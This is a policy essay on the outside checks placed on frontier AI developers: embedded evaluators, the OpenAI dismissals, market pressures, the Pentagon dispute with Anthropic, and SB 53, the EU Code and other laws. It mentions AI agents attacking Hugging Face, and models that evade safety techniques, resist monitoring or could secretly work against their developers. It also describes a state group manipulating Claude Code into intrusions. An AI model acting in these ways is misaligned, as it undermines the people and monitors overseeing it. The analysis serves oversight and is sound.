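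Developers have reasonable concerns about such access. An evaluator may come across trade secrets and later work for a rival, or find something that leads to a lawsuit. Helping an evaluator also takes staff away from other work, including safety work. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators on site, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before joining a competitor. OpenAI was already using several of these measures that summer in a separate review of its monitoring systems by METR and Redwood Research. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the devices they used never left the building. The researchers could still read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, and they found serious flaws. Tight security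 and useful access are therefore compatible, at least on a small scale.

### Who pays, and who may publish

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation and can increasingly afford to refuse such payments. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it examines employ thousands.

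Anthropic announced in September that it would embed evaluators from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and pay for their work directly because it was important and urgent. The company acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and said the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. It was also discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, in which the non-profits would use their own funds.

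AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, sets out conditions for evaluators' independence. Developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. A fixed fee could meet the last condition, but a large consultancy may find it harder to avoid other business with developers whose models its clients want to use.

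Refusing money does not make an evaluator fully independent, because it still relies on developers for access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor has to consider whether an unfavourable report will lose it future work. A non-profit does not depend on sales in the same way, but a developer can still decline to invite it back. A pooled fund would address the problem of payment but not of access if each developer still chose its own evaluators. The neutral board that researchers proposed in 2021 for staged releases would have addressed the problem of access by deciding who got it.

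Evaluators' freedom to publish their findings matters as much as their access. After the summer review, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed. The evaluators said they expected more openness in future. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence in METR's later study of its research.

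Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information under a narrow rule, but could not remove a finding merely because it was embarrassing. The evaluator would say whether the removals affected its conclusions. Serious problems that the developer did not fix would go to its board, and eventually to a government body.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such delays are normal in computer security, because attackers can use a published flaw until someone repairs it. The argument for delay is much weaker when evaluators find that a company broke a promise. Attackers gain nothing from knowing that a company skipped a safety test, and the delay mainly gives the company time to prepare its response.

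### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal the allegation concerned confidential information shared with an outside safety organisation.

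Korbak and Balesni both linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

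On 8 October the three published an open letter to OpenAI's leaders. They wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being the source of a news story about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said Wang had once opened a sensitive email by accident and had told an executive. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping it.

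OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and promised to remain forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. They also said that many OpenAI researchers work with outside safety organisations without trouble, and that the company was finalising its contracts with evaluators.

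Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because OpenAI declined to describe the further breach, which would decide the case. OpenAI has to be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, and it has a fair reason not to publish evidence about individual employees. But Mowshowitz observes that it did not say whether it had told the three what the further breach was. He reports that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, though they had seen no more of the evidence than anyone else.

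If staff think that a conversation with an evaluator could end their career, evaluators will learn less from them, even if OpenAI had good grounds in all three cases. Balesni said that some former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. A clear written rule about what staff may tell evaluators would protect both sides, and the dispute suggests that OpenAI either had no such rule or had not made it clear enough.

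In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as evidence against self-policing, though he helps AI whistleblowers and so is already on one side of this debate. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) draws the narrower conclusion that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report on Hugging Face is a partial exception, but METR could write it only because OpenAI had given it access.

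### What OpenAI's evaluators received

OpenAI did not abandon the programme. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four evaluators. It said the work would also support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September that includes outside audits. The terms vary considerably:

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
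| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitors planned | One training run at first; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
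| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is more than evaluators had in the summer. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying, and can examine records of misbehaviour and versions of the model from different points in training. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. METR and Redwood had no comparable right in their summer review.

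This access is also less than Altman promised. An OpenAI researcher doing a similar assessment could presumably message any colleague who might know something. But if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to speak to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She values such conversations because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

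Apollo also faces a restriction on using what staff tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule gives some protection against publishing rumours, but readers may learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something without learning what it was.

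Goodfire is the least like an independent inspector. Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's research may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its involvement should reassure the public less than METR's or Apollo's. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned in September that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. That could happen if a company cited the number of its evaluators and few readers checked what each was allowed to do.

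Mowshowitz's overall judgment seems right. He welcomes a programme with credible partners and important questions, but says it does not meet Altman's September promise. OpenAI could still keep that promise by widening access after the pilot, since Altman had not set a date for it.

The four tasks cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but none involves checking whether OpenAI is keeping a promise to slow down or stop. METR's first assessment is confined to the largest run, which is the one most worth examining for dangerous behaviour. That assessment could not show whether OpenAI had quietly continued other training during a pause. To check that, an evaluator would need to see how OpenAI was using all its computing power, and would have to report quickly. METR and Redwood published the summary of their summer review on 22 October, ten weeks after finishing the review on 11 August, whereas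 OpenAI's pause in September and October lasted 11 days.

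## What customers, insurers, investors and staff can reward or punish

An evaluator's report makes a developer more careful only if somebody the developer depends on acts on it. Customers, insurers, investors and staff can all do this, and together they largely determine *p*, what a developer loses by breaking a norm in the two-developer game. Their influence depends on what they can withhold and whether they would notice careless conduct in time. The best evidence concerns Anthropic, because it disclosed more about its customers and risks in its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing than private companies usually do.

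### What customers ask for

A business customer can refuse to sign, insist on contract terms or move to a rival. Before signing, large buyers usually send a questionnaire about security, data storage and legal compliance, and some ask for a certificate. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025 under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems. Such a certificate means that an auditor found orderly procedures, not that a particular model is safe, and it gives the buyer little information about how the developer's staff use models that are not yet on sale.

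Customers have changed developers' conduct when the customers themselves were at risk. In 2023 many businesses feared that copyright holders would sue them over text or images a model had produced. That September Microsoft promised to defend its paying customers against such claims, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises within about four months. These promises spread faster than most safety practices have, because buyers knew what they wanted, could check that the contract included it, and would otherwise have had to pay the damages themselves. Buyers have less reason to bargain over harm to other people.

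Spending in 2026 suggests that customers pay for capability and reliability much more than for safety. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. Despite the break-ins that Anthropic admitted in July, its revenue rose 45% from the second quarter to the third.

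That was slow growth by Anthropic's standards, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it mainly to models that users disliked and to the strength of GPT-6 Astra. He adds that Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Some customers may have left either company over these incidents, and we can't tell from the figures how many more would have joined without them. But if buyers had punished OpenAI heavily, it would hardly have done better than its main rival.

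A few customers are big enough to ask for more. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two clients, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. A buyer of that size could demand results from outside tests before each release, prompt notice of serious incidents, and the right to end its contract without penalty if the developer broke its own safety framework. Neither is publicly known to have done so.

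### What downstream users owe in return

Developers also depend on their customers to keep safeguards working. If a software firm builds a coding assistant on a frontier model, the model's developer sees the firm's requests but may know nothing about the people typing them. The firm therefore has to check who its users are, hold them to the developer's usage policy, and give the assistant only the permissions it needs. It should also keep the developer's filters on, even when they annoy paying users.

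Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that people may get around its classifiers and monitoring or disable them by accident, and that its checks on customers vary with how those customers get access, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The filing also describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in September 2025 to try to break into about 30 targets, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic itself detected the group, which would have been harder if the attackers had used Claude through another firm's product.

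Downstream users also need to report failures, because some faults appear only in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that it may not discover new capabilities until after deployment, and might then have to withdraw or retrain a model. A customer that sees an agent exceed its permissions has useful evidence, but may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit. Contracts could help by setting a deadline for such reports and barring the developer from publishing the customer's name.

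### The dispute with the Defense Department

In 2026 the US Department of Defense punished Anthropic for insisting on its usage policy. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not agree to uses that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump announced in February that he had ordered every federal agency to give up Anthropic's technology, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

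On 3 March the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This allowed his department to keep Claude out of both its own work and the work contractors do for it. Anthropic lost a contract worth an estimated $200 million, and OpenAI quickly made a deal without the constraints Anthropic had sought.

The department argues that it cannot rely on a model that might refuse to work during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it showed the court that researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions it would not answer, and that Anthropic had described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if this happened in combat. There is also a democratic argument for the department's position. Congress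 and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and voters cannot remove the head of an AI company who decides differently.

Anthropic says the government retaliated against it for speaking publicly about its limits, and skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The company says in its petition to the appeals court, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the government's reading of the law gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally go elsewhere, and the department did. It had much less need to also stop its contractors from using Claude, unless the model was dangerous to them.

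Two courts have reached opposite results, partly because the two laws define the risk differently:

| | Designation under defence procurement law | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| **Court** | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
| **Who can pose the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
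| **Ruling** | Unlawful, and retaliation for protected speech | Lawful, by two judges to one |
| **Position in November** | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The California judge called the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The Washington majority accepted that Anthropic had shown no hostile intent but held that FASCSA did not require any, while the dissenting judge thought that it required malice. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

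The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the Washington majority found that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy. That is better for free speech than a finding of retaliation, but arguably worse for usage policies, because a developer can then be designated a supply chain risk simply for holding to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

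On 18 November the government asked the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's suit (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear it, because the full court has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

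Anthropic could afford to lose the cancelled contract, which was worth about 1.2% of its $16.3 billion revenue for the first half of 2026. The indirect loss is harder to estimate. The company warns in its filing that, however the litigation ends, other customers may delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protection. A smaller developer, or one that sold mostly to governments, might have given in.

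In the two-developer game, this punishment lowers the payoff for being careful alone, and the rival that takes the contract gains. The department was objecting to limits on use, not to safety testing. An army has as much reason as any other buyer to want a model that behaves predictably, so it could use the same purchasing power to demand better tests. But *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank that urged the court to deny a rehearing cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models. Developers may conclude that being frank about risk gives their opponents material to use against them.

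### Insurers and the losses they will not cover

Insurance could make carelessness expensive before anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer wants cover for an accident that would cost $1 billion and has a 2% chance of happening each year. A premium that just covers expected claims would be $20 million a year. If better monitoring halves the chance, the premium falls to $10 million, so the developer can spend up to $10 million a year on monitoring without losing money, whatever its rivals do.

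The saving depends on an insurer being willing to sell cover and able to tell good monitoring from bad. Many general insurers have preferred to limit their exposure. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that insurers can use from January 2026 to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader clause for several kinds of policy, which excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI.

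Some specialist insurers cover AI risks that others exclude. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025 that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and ties its cover to independent tests against that standard, which gives businesses a financial reason to test their agents. But these products mainly suit firms that deploy AI and worry about wrong answers or leaked data, and have much less influence on how a frontier developer trains its next model.

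The largest risks may be uninsurable. Anthropic's filing says that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also warns that the company's "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Insurers have no past claims of this kind from which to calculate a premium. A fault in one widely used model could also affect thousands of policyholders at once, whereas house fires mostly happen separately.

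The developer cannot pay for unlimited damage either. If a company worth $1.3 trillion caused $5 trillion of harm, its owners could lose about a quarter of that amount, and the victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. This weakens the financial incentive to prevent the most damaging accidents. There is no public case of an insurer making a frontier developer delay or change a model.

### What investors learn, and what they can do about it

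A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its material risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of its prospectus to risks. Besides its training delay, it disclosed that its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research. It also said that the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

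These statements are useful because managers and their lawyers have to stand behind them. They also protect the company, since shareholders will find it harder to complain of a danger it described in advance. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic uses the filing to play down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to look like a normal company.

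Shareholders can do little with what they learn, apart from selling. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Outside shareholders therefore cannot force Anthropic to be more careful, and they cannot easily force it to hurry. That trade-off may be reasonable for a company that wants to keep the option of pausing.

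Long-term contracts may put more pressure on Anthropic to hurry than its shareholders do. The New Republic, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic has agreements for $475 billion of computing power over the next decade, or about $0.9 billion a week if spread evenly, and cannot cancel most of them. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it releases a new model, while its revenue depends on how much customers use its models. In its filing, Anthropic warns that slower growth could strain its finances and increase the risk of default. It can still sell its older models during a pause, but a long pause would become harder to afford if rivals' newer models drew customers away.

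There is little evidence that investors reward caution. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., dropped a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. Others bought shares after Anthropic disclosed its training delay, so they were at least willing to tolerate one. The company's market value at the end of November was below the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion the press had expected, but too many things affect a share price to attribute the difference to safety.

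### Staff who can leave or speak

Staff can see much that customers and shareholders cannot, including failed tests, skipped reviews and what models do during training. They are also hard to replace, because few people know how to train a frontier model. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. No customer or investor has reversed a major decision at a frontier developer so quickly and publicly. Staff who want caution can use the threat of leaving to press for it, but here they used it to defend their chief executive against a board whose duty was to the company's safety mission. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares.

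Employees have also won limits on how AI is used. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025. The policy had lasted a long time by the standards of this industry, but it depended on managers, who could reverse it.

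Speaking out is riskier than leaving quietly. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped these terms after journalists exposed them. OpenAI's dismissals in the autumn of 2026 gave staff another reason to be cautious. Employees can reduce the personal risk by acting together, as they did in the letter "Pacing the Frontier".

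Since January 2026, California law has protected employees of large AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law doesn't clearly protect engineers outside those safety roles, or safety researchers who take their concerns to an outside evaluator or a journalist. Employees might turn to an evaluator or a journalist when the authorities lack the expertise to judge a technical warning.

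After a stock-market listing, employees can sell shares and so can more easily afford to resign, although shares they have yet to earn give them a reason to stay and to avoid harming the price. Anthropic's employees can also vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz points out that employees and founders together can overrule the Trust, so employees could end up protecting its independence or removing it.

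### Which penalties are large enough, and early enough

Suppose a careless release earns a developer an extra $1 billion but has a 5% chance of causing a failure that outsiders notice. The failure would have to cost the developer more than $20 billion to make the gamble unprofitable on average. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If two customers supplied a fifth of that and both left, Anthropic would lose about $13 billion in revenue a year at that rate. They would have to stay away for about 18 months for the loss to reach $20 billion, even if every lost dollar had been profit.

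Large customers acting together are among the few private groups that could make careless conduct unprofitable. But they would normally act after harm was visible, and in 2026 most kept buying. Shareholders also react mainly to visible losses. Insurers can charge for risk in advance, but only for losses small and familiar enough to price.

Staff have the best chance of stopping a dangerous model before it harms anyone. A few dozen key researchers could delay the next model by months if they refused to work on it, and they would not need to wait for an accident to know something was wrong. A developer can discourage them by dividing up information, tying their wealth to its share price or dismissing those who talk to outsiders. It may also need them less as AI takes over more of its research. Anthropic warns in its own filing that it could lose sight of its operations as it relies more heavily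 on Claude. Its employees would then lose sight of them too.

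## How voluntary practice becomes law

Customers and investors punish a careless developer mainly when it looks worse than its rivals. A government can fine a developer even if every rival is just as careless, so a law can change behaviour where a norm has failed or never formed. But lawmakers have taken most of their rules for frontier models from practices that developers had already adopted. Williams and Freund observe that companies' safety frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

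### Why lawmakers copy existing practice

One reason is that governments lack expertise. To set a legal threshold for help with biological weapons, officials would have to design tests, run them and revise them every few months. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, enforces SB 53, which had been in effect for several weeks by February 2026. That month he was still strengthening his office's knowledge of AI, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

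Long experience regulating other products would not fully solve this. The US Food and Drug Administration examines the evidence for a medical device before anyone can sell it, and can withdraw its approval later. Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong, and notes that it had authorised more than 1,250 devices using AI by early 2025. But most of those did one narrow job, and none used generative AI.

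By copying existing practice, lawmakers also answer the complaint that a rule is impossible to follow. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. A company can hardly call a duty unworkable when its main competitors have been carrying it out for two years.

Companies also resist a law less when it requires something they already do. Anthropic supported SB 53, although industry groups opposed it. But developers adopt the easiest practices first, so lawmakers who copy existing practices tend to miss the harder ones. The American state laws adopted the practices of publishing frameworks and reports on new models, but they did not require a developer to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, unless it had promised to in its own framework.

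### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties fall on large developers, meaning those that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. As the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out, a large developer must:

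- publish a safety framework and comply with it;
- publish a report on each new model no later than its release, summarising the risk assessments and any part that outsiders played in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
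- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or its compliance with its framework.

Developers can use a system card as the report that the law requires on a new model, so the law turns the industry's best-established norm into a duty and adds a deadline. If Google released a model covered by the law today and published the card 22 days later, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would probably break the law. The law exempts models that a developer shares mainly for development or evaluation, but a release to hundreds of millions of free users would hardly qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports are public, whereas the EU's equivalent duties involve disclosure to regulators.

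SB 53 is less demanding about what goes into the framework. It lists ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The law's force comes from requiring developers to follow the frameworks they write. If a developer breaks its own framework, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is.

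Earlier drafts of the act were tougher. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made assessments of internal use confidential. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* adds that initial proposals included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine alone will not deter a company that size, although a public finding that it broke its safety rules might.

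### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these requirements. The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025.

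The Code's chapter on safety and security resembles a developer's framework, with oversight by a regulator added. It names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must define risk levels that can be measured by a model's capabilities, and send a report to the Commission's AI Office when they release a model. They must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

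Unlike SB 53, the Code includes a stopping rule. A signatory may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the rule is less strict than it sounds, but the AI Office can question those criteria. Anthropic signed the Code about seven months before it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove the broad promise to stop.

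Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and about 20 other companies signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Mistral signed the Code, but by December 2025 it still had not published the safety framework it had promised at Seoul in 2024. A European company with large models can ignore a summit pledge more easily than the AI Act.

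Although signing is voluntary, the Act's duties are mandatory, so Meta has to show its compliance another way. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before then into compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

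For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion. Suppose careless conduct earns a company an extra $1 billion. A $2 billion fine makes the conduct unprofitable on average if the chance of paying it is above 50%. With fines of $1 million each, California would have to prove a thousand violations to take away the gain.

### New York, Illinois and the question of who audits

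New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's SB 53, and the final act omits the ban. It still goes further than SB 53 in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a dedicated state office oversees them, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

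Illinois' SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028. The state is moving ahead of industry norms, because few developers had arranged such audits when legislators took up the idea. Anthropic has its main procedures reviewed externally every year, but most companies' frameworks scored poorly even on internal audit.

An audit duty raises the question of who is fit to be an auditor, and two Californian bills tried to answer it. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and developers. Certification would have given a developer some protection against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Companies might welcome this, but would also have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, as introduced, would require auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by them.

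| Law | Practice it takes over | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks and system cards | A deadline for reports; a duty to follow the framework; penalties up to $1 million |
| EU AI Act and Code | Frameworks, tests, outside evaluation, a promise not to proceed with unacceptable risk | A regulator that can demand information, restrict models and impose large fines |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Faster incident reports and a dedicated office |
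| Illinois SB 315 | Outside checks, which few developers had | A compulsory audit every year |

### No equivalent law from Congress

Congress had passed no comparable law by the autumn of 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would be much stricter than SB 53. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill would put the government in charge of testing rather than have it enforce companies' own rules, so it would need expertise that most regulators lack.

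Much of the federal argument has been about whether states may regulate AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Some members of Congress then tried to put a similar ban in that year's defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general, including California's Bonta, opposed it (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left it out. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court.

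Supporters of a single national rule reasonably argue that developers release the same model everywhere, so several state definitions of an incident would add paperwork without necessarily adding safety. California accepted this argument on a smaller scale in SB 53, which prevents its cities and counties from making separate rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models. The state can also let developers follow federal rules on incident reports if those are at least roughly as strict. But the argument doesn't justify banning state laws without a federal replacement, which would leave developers free to drop practices they now have to follow.

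A duty under SB 53 also doesn't apply if it directly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The armed forces could therefore agree on terms with a developer that override its duties in California, and the public might not find out.

After the break-ins of summer 2026, a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to Congress again, this time asking it to regulate large AI developers immediately (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). Trump instead signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the leading companies at the end of September.

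### When a company can be punished for its own promises

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules favours companies that promise less. Suppose one developer promises to release a model only after outside testers have spent 200 hours trying and failing to get past its filters, while another promises only "appropriate" safeguards. If both release their models after 50 hours of testing, the first has broken its own rules and the second probably has not.

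Unclear rules can lead to disputes, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research. It alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing the model without them.

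OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the report published with the model. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment.

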